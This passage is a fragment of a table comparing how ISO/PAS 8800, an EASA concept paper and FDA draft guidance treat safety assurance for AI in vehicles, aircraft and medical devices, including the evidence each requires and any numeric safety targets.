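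| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | AI system within the vehicle; no propagation formula | Data, safety requirements, assurance argument | No general figure |
| EASA concept paper | Non-binding guidance, March 2024 | Both, through separate assessments | Data, expected performance on new data, system safety assessment | Existing aircraft safety targets |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Draft, January 2025 | Mainly the device as a whole | Data, performance with confidence intervals, monitoring plan | No general figure |
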